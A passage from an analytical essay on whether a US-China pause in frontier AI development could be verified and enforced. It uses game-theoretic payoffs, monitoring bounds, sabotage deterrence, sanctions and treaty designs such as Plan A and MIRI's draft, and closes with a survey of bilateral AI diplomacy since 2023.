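6. The country that kept its word then restarts its own programme or goes on waiting. If it restarts, both get R. If it waits, or if no finding arrives in time, the cheat gets T and the other country gets S.

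The analysis starts with the last step, the rival's response, because a country has no reason to fear being caught cheating if its rival would not respond. By restarting, the rival regains half of strategic control, worth 2, with a 60 percent chance of surviving, so its expected gain is 1.2. It also spends 0.6 more and raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2. The gain exceeds these combined losses of 0.8, so a country that discovered a breakout would restart, which makes its threat to do so credible.

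### The least monitoring that deters

A country that complies gets 2.5. If it cheats and gets away with it, it gets 3.2, or 0.7 more. If inspectors expose it in time, it gets 1.0, or 1.5 less. On average, cheating therefore stops being better than complying once the chance of timely exposure reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent.

The general formula follows from the same comparison. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, the chance that none arrives within a window of w months is e^(−mw). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

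- e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Solving for m gives the lower bound on monitoring:

- m ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.032 findings a month. A system that weak would take 31 months on average to detect a breakout.

This detection rate works because it only has to make cheating an unattractive gamble. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. That would matter a great deal if a government cheated because it valued control more than its rival supposed, or because it was overconfident about its own secrecy. Holding the chance of success down to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month. At the example's prices, that would cost each country about 5.2, twice what mutual restraint is worth to it.

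### The most that both countries will pay

A country accepts monitoring only if restraint, after paying for it, is still at least as good as a race. This gives the upper bound. Writing η for the price of one unit of monitoring,

- m ≤ (C − R) / η

If each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and monitoring costs 27 per finding a month, neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. The agreement needs 0.032 findings a month at the start, which costs each country 0.86. That leaves each with 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from a race, so an agreement is possible. But even if they spent the whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would still have a 51 percent chance of succeeding.

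The two bounds meet when the window is 6.9 months long. Gan calls this the critical window, because with any less time the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the countries will pay. Nobody knows the real price of monitoring. The critical window falls to 3.4 months if the price is halved and rises to 13.8 months if it is doubled. Only 12 months are available at the start, so at double the price no agreement is possible.

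The price of monitoring covers only resources, not the harm from secrets that inspection can reveal, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. If that harm were as large for each country as that price, the effective price would double and the two governments would never sign.

Monitoring within the two bounds makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but a mutual race is also an equilibrium. Even with this monitoring, restraint would hold only if each government expected the other to comply.

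### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In Gan's scenario, the stock of computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with its square root, so a country's own research could run twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two. A follower that broke out of the pause later would therefore need less time to reach the leader's paused level from the same starting point. Over two years, its catch-up time falls by less than three quarters, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, which extra chips do not speed up in the model.

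| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed each month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The follower's catch-up time drops below the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for it. The visible lead has not changed, so it is a poor guide to how safe the leader is.

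A fixed deadline for detecting cheating would therefore fail. Suppose the treaty required inspectors to find any breakout within ten months, which is fast enough on the first day. If the follower broke out a year later, it would catch up after 8.6 months, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still find the breakout too late.

The date also depends on other assumptions. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, cooperation holds only to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. Cooperation also holds only to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart, so the game would no longer apply.

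Gan assumes that the value of winning stays fixed. If stronger AI raised the value of strategic control from 4 to 8, as in the earlier example of a penalty that becomes too weak, the same formulas would give a critical window of 8.9 months, and the agreement would end around month 11. A pause would therefore end sooner if it led both governments to value winning more.

The opposite objection is that the game treats being overtaken as defeat, even though the overtaken leader still finishes first in the simulation. The time limit for catching cheating therefore applies only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself.

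### Rivals that are nearly equal

A large American lead would make an agreement easier to police. The follower in the main example relies mostly on copying, which slows down as the gap closes. A follower with more chips of its own would depend less on copying and leave the leader less time to catch cheating.

| The two countries | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
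|---|---|---|
| Follower's own research at 13% of the leader's speed | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| At 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| At 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Equal computing power, follower six months behind and not copying | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal in everything, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal in everything, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal in everything, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

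The second and third rows may be closer to the truth than the first, because Parrack's figures for computing power put China's own research at about a third of the American speed. If so, an agreement would last between two and a half and eight months under the example's assumptions.

Between countries with equally capable AI, a secret advance immediately puts the country that makes it ahead, and monitoring could not prevent that. An agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. The lower rows of the table therefore start from the size of a decisive lead, in months of full-speed progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state would have to be many levels ahead to dominate its rival, which would give inspectors more time.

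Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. If monitoring cost half as much, the follower with equal computing power could join an agreement that was impossible before, though Gan's formulas imply that the agreement would last only about five months.

The last date also depends on how strategic control would be divided. In the main example, each country gets half. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expected 60 percent, it would be month 2.9. If the follower expected 55 percent, it would be month 25.7. A leader that wanted a long pause would therefore have a selfish reason to offer its rival generous terms.

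### Safety research as part of the deal

A treaty can also last longer if it makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's scenario, the follower's safety research normally proceeds at half the leader's speed. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's speed, and inspectors check that it does, the simulated chance of catastrophe with a 36-month mutual pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

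Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. A country gains no more from a breakout than before, because cheating forfeits the benefit of matched research. The small rise in C makes cheating less tempting and makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window shrinks from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and cooperation holds to month 25.5. The extension would still be worthwhile if monitoring cost 27 percent more.

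Deciding what inspectors would check is harder. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of each. It suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of work they count as safety research, with a few exceptions. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because its competitors would get the results too. Between two countries, the same rule would spread safety findings along with any capability gains that came with them. The group's illustration assumes that devoting 25 percent of computing power to safety advances capability as much as devoting an extra 5 percent directly to capability. Gan's model assumes no such side effect, so 25.5 months is probably generous.

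### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40 percent in the game and 80 percent in the simulation. If governments believed the higher figure, R in the example would fall to 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. A country that kept waiting while its rival advanced would get at least 0, even if a lone racer were just as dangerous as two, so it would not restart after discovering a breakout. The rival would know this, so better monitoring would not deter it.

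Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and at the baseline price of monitoring an agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. Something else would have to keep the two countries in the agreement for the first six months. A milder response than a full race might work, since a country could credibly threaten measures that did not endanger itself, but the game lets countries only race or keep waiting.

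If a race carried a lower chance of catastrophe, such as 28 percent, the threat would be credible from the start, but the countries would gain so little from avoiding a race that they would barely pay for monitoring. At 28 percent, the agreement would last until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

These results depend on a guessed starting point, a 75 percent risk from full-speed development. The simulation takes this figure from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. Regardless of the exact figure, fear of catastrophe raises the value of keeping an agreement but can also take away the usual way of enforcing it.

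### False alarms

Every finding in the game is true, but real monitoring of AI could not guarantee that. Repeating a training run doesn't always reproduce the same numbers, and estimates of how much computation a data centre has done will be somewhat wrong even when its owner is honest.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the other country is cheating. The monitoring system catches 32 percent of cheats within the year, as in the example. It also has a 10 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing a country that is complying. In 1,000 such years:

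- The country cheats in 50, and the system raises the alarm in 16 of them.
- It complies in 950, and the system raises the alarm in 95 of them.

Only 16 of the 111 alarms, or 14 percent, are real. These rates are invented, but in general, the better deterrence works, the rarer cheating becomes and the more likely any given alarm is to be false.

If a government restarts after an alarm, its payoff rises by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.0, if its rival is cheating, but falls by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0, if its rival is honest, because restarting sets off a race. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival is cheating, and an alarm that is right 14 percent of the time provides far less certainty than that. But if governments ignore such alarms, the alarms don't deter cheating. If governments always respond, two honest countries that get one false alarm every ten years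 on average have a 41 percent chance of starting a race within five years.

More sensitive monitoring does little to solve this. Even if the system caught 90 percent of cheats, with no change in the rate of false alarms, an alarm would be right only about a third of the time. At the original detection rate, a single alarm would be worth acting on only if the system raised a false alarm about an honest country less than once in 200 years.

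A second check is more realistic. Suppose each alarm triggers a special inspection that confirms 80 percent of real breakouts and wrongly confirms 2 percent of false alarms. A confirmed alarm would then be right 87 percent of the time, which is enough to justify restarting. The first check would have to catch about 40 percent of cheats instead of 32, to make up for those the inspection missed. The inspection would also take time. In the main example, a month-long inspection would have the same effect as a month's delay in restarting, and the agreement would run out at month 14.8.

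Gan's game leaves out false findings and repeated renewals. Gan acknowledges that false findings could make agreements harder and that repeated renewals could make them easier. A government that expects to renew a pause many times has more to lose by cheating once.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance under joint limits, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train AI only in audited centres.

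Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, says the plan has an end date because arms agreements don't last and some chips would stay hidden. The START treaties held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

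If that calculation is right, hidden chips are a smaller worry than a government throwing the inspectors out and using its declared data centres. With a ten-year window, Gan's lower bound falls to about 0.003 findings a month, a tenth of the rate required in the main example. The other side would notice an expulsion at once, and the danger would depend on how long it had to respond.

On Gan's baseline figures, cooperation lasts only 18.9 months, so a five-year pause is far too long. Plan A differs from the baseline in that both countries would raise their limits together, entering the pause as near equals, and computing power would grow more slowly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, puts the growth between 2033 and 2040 at about a hundredfold, or roughly one doubling a year instead of the baseline's two.

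With that slower growth, and assuming that a 12-month lead is decisive, the formula for equal rivals implies that an agreement would hold for about 22 months. It would hold for almost four years if monitoring cost half as much, and for the full five years if it cost a third as much. These estimates may be too optimistic. In Gan's model, research with expert-level AI is ten times as fast as when the model's own pause begins, so a decisive lead might take much less than 12 months to build.

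Sharing the benefits of the pause might help more than cheaper inspection. Plan A lets both countries keep using their expert-level AI, and Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. If these benefits raised C in the example from 2.5 to 3.0, and a country that cheated lost the extra benefit, the critical window would fall from 6.9 months to 1.3. That is short enough for the agreement to last the five years at the original price of monitoring.

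The "dry tinder" in Forethought's title is the computing power that accumulates while the deal holds. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses an estimate from the plan's authors that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it might take a single day. Gan's square-root rule implies a smaller speedup, but the explosion would still take only about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040.

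Both rules extrapolate a rough estimate over an enormous range, and experiments or chip failures might slow progress in ways that neither captures. Even so, the direction of the problem seems right. A race that began in 2040 would probably be much more dangerous than one that began in 2030, unless safety research had kept up. The greater danger would give both countries more reason to keep the agreement, but less reason to carry out a threat to restart.

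The AI Futures Project recognises the danger and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the deal collapsed. This would remove the chips needed for a race, but it would make false alarms much more harmful. The special inspection in the earlier example took a month, and a government facing a breakout that could succeed in days would have to decide whether to destroy the chips before the inspectors had reported.

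## What could hold an agreement together after cheating

Monitoring deters cheating only if getting caught has bad consequences. In Gan's game, the injured country goes back to racing. Rivals usually enforce promises this way when there is no court. Whoever breaks the promise gains once, then is worse off for as long as the two keep dealing with each other.

### Punishment needs a later round

Suppose the two countries face the same choice in round after round, with Gan's payoffs each time, and any cheating sets off a permanent race. Write β for the weight a government gives to the next round, so that at β = 0.5 a payoff next time counts half as much as the same payoff now. A country that always complies gets C in every round, which adds up to C/(1 − β). A country that cheats gets T once and R ever after, or T + βR/(1 − β). Complying is at least as good when

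- β ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. This equals the chance of exposure that deterred a breakout in the monitoring game, because a government that cheats risks the same loss for the same gain in both games. A government could keep its word even if it cared only a third as much about the next round as about this one.

The race can be temporary. One round of racing, followed by a return to restraint, is enough if β is at least 0.47, and two rounds are enough if it is at least 0.35. Shorter punishments also do less damage when the alarm was false. Slow detection raises the required β, to at least 0.75 if the other side takes four rounds to notice the cheating.

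This assumes that the injured country can still race in the next round. Suppose a breakout has a chance g of giving the cheating country a permanent advantage, so that it receives T in every later round. The minimum β, the weight a government puts on the future, becomes 0.32/(1 − g). At g = 50 percent, β has to be at least 0.64. Once g passes 68 percent, β would have to exceed 1, so no weight on the future is enough. Patience may then encourage cheating, because a patient government values a permanent advantage more.

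Abraham and colleagues derive the same formula differently, from a repeated model that ends when AGI arrives. If returns before then are the same at every pace of development, the threat of a permanent race deters cheating when the chance that a round passes without AGI is at least (T − C)/(T − R). A round is the time the other side needs to notice and respond. With Gan's payoffs, the threat therefore fails if AGI is more than 68 percent likely to arrive before the response. Tan also notes that the loser has no credible second strike like the one that sustains nuclear deterrence.

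People disagree about whether a single breakout could be so final, as the discussion of decisive advantage showed. If it could, an agreement would need a penalty that takes effect before the breakout succeeds, or one that works afterwards without anyone having to be strong enough to impose it.

Patell and Guest describe a speculative penalty of the latter kind. Under their proposal, an American first strike would cause key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, to lock or degrade automatically. A similar mechanism could punish a breakout from a pause. A country could try to evade it by training new AI systems that lack the trigger, so Patell and Guest suggest that building such systems should also set off the penalty. That brings back the problem of detecting secret projects. Both sides would also have to trust the process for identifying violations, since a false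 alarm could cripple an innocent country.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose stopping a breakout while it is under way. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would wreck the project. It would start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would begin such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without force behind it.

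In Gan's example, a country that cheats and has its project sabotaged returns to the pause without the money it spent on development, for a payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.9. The threat of sabotage deters a breakout if it has at least a 54 percent chance of working. The threat of a race needs only a 32 percent chance because a race is much worse for the cheat, but it is also much worse for the country carrying out the threat. Successful sabotage restores the pause, which is worth 2.5 to that country, while restarting the race brings it 1.0. Sabotage therefore remains attractive even when a race would be too deadly to threaten.

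The idea also looks frightening under the same numbers. If sabotage were sure to stop the breakout, the injured country would prefer it to a race as long as the chance of starting a war that left the country with nothing was below 60 percent.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states attack other countries' nuclear programmes, but they are weak evidence that such attacks deter. The Allies were already at war with Germany. Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

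The critics raise several different problems.

- **Visibility.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that governments would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.
- **Means.** According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the threat isn't credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* expects AI to help projects fix their own security flaws. If that ruled out cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left.
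- **Red lines.** A missile that lands on the wrong side of an unstated line could start a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, or how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. It is also unclear whether companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war that used their AI.
- **Duration.** Better chips and algorithms eventually make a dangerous project possible without a large data centre, so sabotage can delay progress but probably not halt it for good.

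Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that both governments have to believe in the threat for it to work. A leader who thought AI was neither very dangerous nor very powerful might push ahead without realising he was provoking anyone. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival's hackers had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

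In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival, whether or not anyone had designed a system around such threats. They conclude that the practical choice is between an improvised version of this threat and one with stabilising measures. This is a fair answer to those who object to sabotage as such, but the threat could still fail against a project that is hidden or hardened against attack.

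An agreement could help with some of these problems by setting a written cap on training, so that both sides knew the limit, and by allowing inspections, which would supply evidence that spies might miss. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that states could deliberately increase both visibility and their capacity for sabotage to make the balance more stable. But a state that opened its data centres to inspection would be giving its rival a better list of targets, and Coe and Vaynman think this danger keeps arms control rare. Sabotage would probably work better as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one.

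The threat of attack also addresses only part of the danger. A state deterred from seeking dominance might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, and a rival that saw only commercial motives would have no reason to attack.

### When both sides sabotage each other

MAIM uses the threat of sabotage to enforce restraint, and it succeeds if nobody has to carry out the threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth. But if they play only once, sabotage is the dominant choice, so each country sabotages the other and both end up poorer than if they had cooperated. In this game, sabotage is the cheating that an agreement would have to prevent.

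Root then makes the game more realistic in stages. He adds "wonder weapons" that might come with a breakthrough in AGI, lets the countries play repeatedly, and allows pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Repetition has this effect here even though it makes cooperation possible in the textbook game above. It helps when each round starts afresh and a cheat can be punished in the next one, but it can hurt when a gain made in one round leaves a country stronger in all the later ones.

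Cooperation becomes possible again when Root includes in the model dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology. Cooperation therefore depends on both governments taking those dangers seriously, as it did in the models that turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Paying the follower to stay out

An agreement can also rely less on punishment if restraint is worth more. If shared benefits raised C from 2.5 to 3.0 in the example, and a government that cheated lost them, the minimum weight each government had to put on the future would fall from 0.32 to 0.09. If both governments were patient enough, the agreement could then survive up to a 91 percent chance, rather than 68 percent, that a breakout would be decisive.

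It is hard to get the leader to keep compensating the laggard. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain that might enforce itself. In the model, a leader and a laggard each build up a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, which earns them money every period. Research costs money and sometimes goes wrong, harming both countries. Any new discovery may be the one that produces transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the first country to reach it and imposes a lasting cost on the other.

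The bargain works as follows:

1. The laggard does no research of its own.
2. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and both go back to competing.
4. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI.

The leader is certain to arrive first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for the research, and both have fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

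A larger lead can make the bargain harder. Where ordinary AI is so profitable that even a laggard with no chance of winning would continue its research, the leader will share only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it, but the laggard will stay out of the race only if it is far enough behind. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, both countries accept the bargain when the gap is two discoveries. When the gap is one, the laggard would rather race, and when it is three or more, the leader would rather not share. The example assumes that losing the race is equally bad for both countries. If losing were only a quarter as bad, no gap would work, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. High stakes can therefore make a deal possible, which is the opposite of what one would expect from most of the models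 discussed so far.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard sustains an agreement better than paying it cash. Under a cash deal, the leader pulls further ahead each year, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the payments stop. Foreseeing this, the laggard would start racing shortly before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing if the leader cheats. Sharing is most useful when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

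The same feature lets the bargain survive without inspectors. In one extension of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard still complies in some cases, because research is expensive, an accident might expose it, and it keeps receiving free technology as long as it complies. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on each scheduled date. That arrangement can collapse by accident, because an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over, which looks the same as cheating. Stafford and Trager examine these two cases separately, so they don't show that a deal would hold if neither side could see what the other was doing.

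This is a way to prevent a race but not a mutual pause, because the leader keeps working towards transformative AI while the laggard gives up. Beijing would have to accept that America would get there first, in return for a steady supply of slightly older American AI. It is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing if it thought the first system would be decisive. The danger from the leader's own research would also remain, and in Gan's simulation the leader's systems account for most of the risk.

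The two countries could adapt the mechanism to a pause by sharing medical, scientific or safety applications of the AI they already had. The benefits would arrive during the agreement, so neither government would have to trust the other's promise about what it would do after building a superintelligence. But the shared applications would have to be useful without helping either country break out of the pause, and AI capabilities are difficult to separate in this way.

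### Sanctions and the supply of chips

Economic sanctions are the familiar penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps sensitive to quite small violations, but they find few concrete proposals beyond severe sanctions. The United States and China trade enough with each other that each could hurt the other badly. But sanctions take years to do their damage, while a follower in the example needs only 12 months to catch up. A government that expected to emerge with overwhelming power might also expect to get the sanctions lifted.

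Cutting off advanced chips is more precise because it denies the cheating country something it needs, but it doesn't affect the chips that country already has. As an earlier section showed, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3 months. A cutoff would do far more against a country just starting to build up its computing power than against one with full data centres.

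The threat of cutting off chips is also one-sided. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands dominate the manufacturing process. China can't deprive the United States of chips in the same way, though it could restrict the rare earths that much of the electronics industry uses. Because the United States already restricts chip exports to China, it would have to relax those controls before the threat could help enforce an agreement.

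| Support | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Return to racing | A breakout that can still be answered, and a race the injured side would rather join than avoid | The first breakout is decisive, or the race is too deadly to threaten |
| Sabotage | Sight of the project and the means to wreck it | The project is hidden or hardened, or the attack leads to war |
| Automatic penalties | A trigger both sides trust and assets the cheat can't replace | A false alarm, or new systems built without the trigger |
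| Shared benefits | A gap of the right size and a steady supply of things worth sharing | The leader stops needing the follower, or the gifts help a breakout |
| Sanctions | Trade the cheat can't afford to lose | The breakout succeeds before the damage is done |
| Chip cutoff | Dependence on foreign suppliers who all cooperate | The cheat has enough chips already or makes its own |

Most of these ways of holding an agreement together are weakest when AI is close to giving one side a decisive lead. By then there is little time to punish cheating, and the benefits of further cooperation look small compared with that lead. Sabotage is the main exception, because a government would have the strongest reason to use it then. An agreement could therefore rely on shared benefits and the threat of a renewed race in its early years, but it would later depend more on force, unless safety research had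 by then made AI less dangerous to build.

### Other countries and open models

Even if the United States and China kept the agreement, a third country could continue the work it restricts. By the figures quoted earlier, about 18 percent of the world's computing power is outside the two countries. That is more than twice China's share, but it is spread over many countries with no common project.

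In the short run, the United States and China could probably hold back most other countries. Few countries can make advanced chips, and few could withstand losing both the American and the Chinese market. Hendrycks and colleagues already want governments to control chips to keep them from rogue actors such as terrorists. A US-Chinese agreement could use the same system against any country that stayed outside, if Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperated. This control would weaken the longer a pause lasted, because better algorithms would let a country do more with the chips it had.

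Openly released models pose a different problem because nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. Anyone with enough chips can train the model further, which costs far less than starting from nothing. A pause would therefore have to cover publication as well as training. That would be a significant concession from China, whose companies have won much of their international following with open models. It would prevent the release of more capable open models, though those already published would remain in circulation.

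In negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), two rivals bargained with the rest of the world. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that many more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed to ban transfers of the weapons to states without them. According to Stafford and Trager, those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The superpowers especially wanted to win over the countries that could have built a bomb within a few years. Those countries insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the final text of 1968 guaranteed it. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

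Researchers dispute how far the bargain explains that number. Some states had an ally's nuclear weapons to protect them, and some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek a bomb. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The case is better evidence that excluded countries will demand something in return than that meeting that demand will work. The leaders in an AI pause would also have a more defensible position than the nuclear powers, which gave away reactors but kept their bombs, because they would be asking others to give up something they had themselves promised not to build.

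### Joining, thresholds and leaving

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and inspectors would continuously check data centres. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and require states to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At the chip speed used in the verification section, about 80 H100s could reach the banned level within a year, while 16 would need about five years. The low registration threshold therefore makes the training limit enforceable.

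Low thresholds leave more room for algorithms to improve before a permitted run becomes dangerous. They also cover universities and small companies all over the world, so a treaty like this needs almost every country to take part. MIRI's draft gives states a strong reason to join by allowing members to act against dangerous projects in non-member states too, first through measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, through sabotage or military force. In effect, it puts MAIM into a treaty with a written red line. A country that had never agreed to the line might see enforcement as aggression, and the objections about escalation would apply in full if it had nuclear weapons.

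The conditional AI safety treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would require less at the start. Developers above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments would find this easier to sign because nothing has to stop on the first day. But the institutes would have to order a halt just when the systems were becoming most valuable, and the country in the lead would have the most reason to dispute their judgment.

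Any treaty must also say how a member can leave. The NPT requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. For AI, the notice period matters because an open withdrawal could be as dangerous as a secret breakout. A follower that left Gan's pause after a year would need 8.6 months to catch up, so three months' notice would give the other side little extra time to prepare.

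MIRI's draft treaty requires a year's notice before a state withdraws, and the state would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips during that year. That would make withdrawal fairly safe for everyone else. Members could plausibly enforce this requirement against a small country, but they could enforce it against the United States or China only by the kind of attack that the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary.

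## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Since 2023 they have endorsed a multilateral declaration, held talks and made a handful of commitments at leaders' summits. The declaration and the commitments are political statements that no court could enforce.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Its signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and resolved to work together on such risks. They set no limits on AI and promised no reports or inspections. China's participation still mattered because each government now knew that the other had publicly accepted the danger. This provided a small part of the common knowledge that mutual restraint needs.

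Later that month, President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the talks "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that they produced no joint statement, cooperation project or set of rules. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The talks then lapsed.

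The most specific commitment of this period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. Nobody can verify it either, because that would mean examining the software and procedures of each country's nuclear command.

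The promise also allows AI to advise the person who decides. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. It recommends looking for red lines that both sides could accept.

### Talks resume in Beijing

AI had become more alarming by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thought he was right to put it on the agenda. American models were already finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon do the same.

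On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House gave the agreement less prominence. The agency report in Hindustan Times, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, summarises the American list of results, from rare earths to Boeing aircraft and poultry, without mentioning AI.

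The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the planned talks would be about best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. This is the easiest part of the problem to agree on, since neither government loses anything when the other stops a terrorist, but it leaves out what each country's own developers are building.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

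Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American wording, as it appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is close to China's wording in the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

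| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
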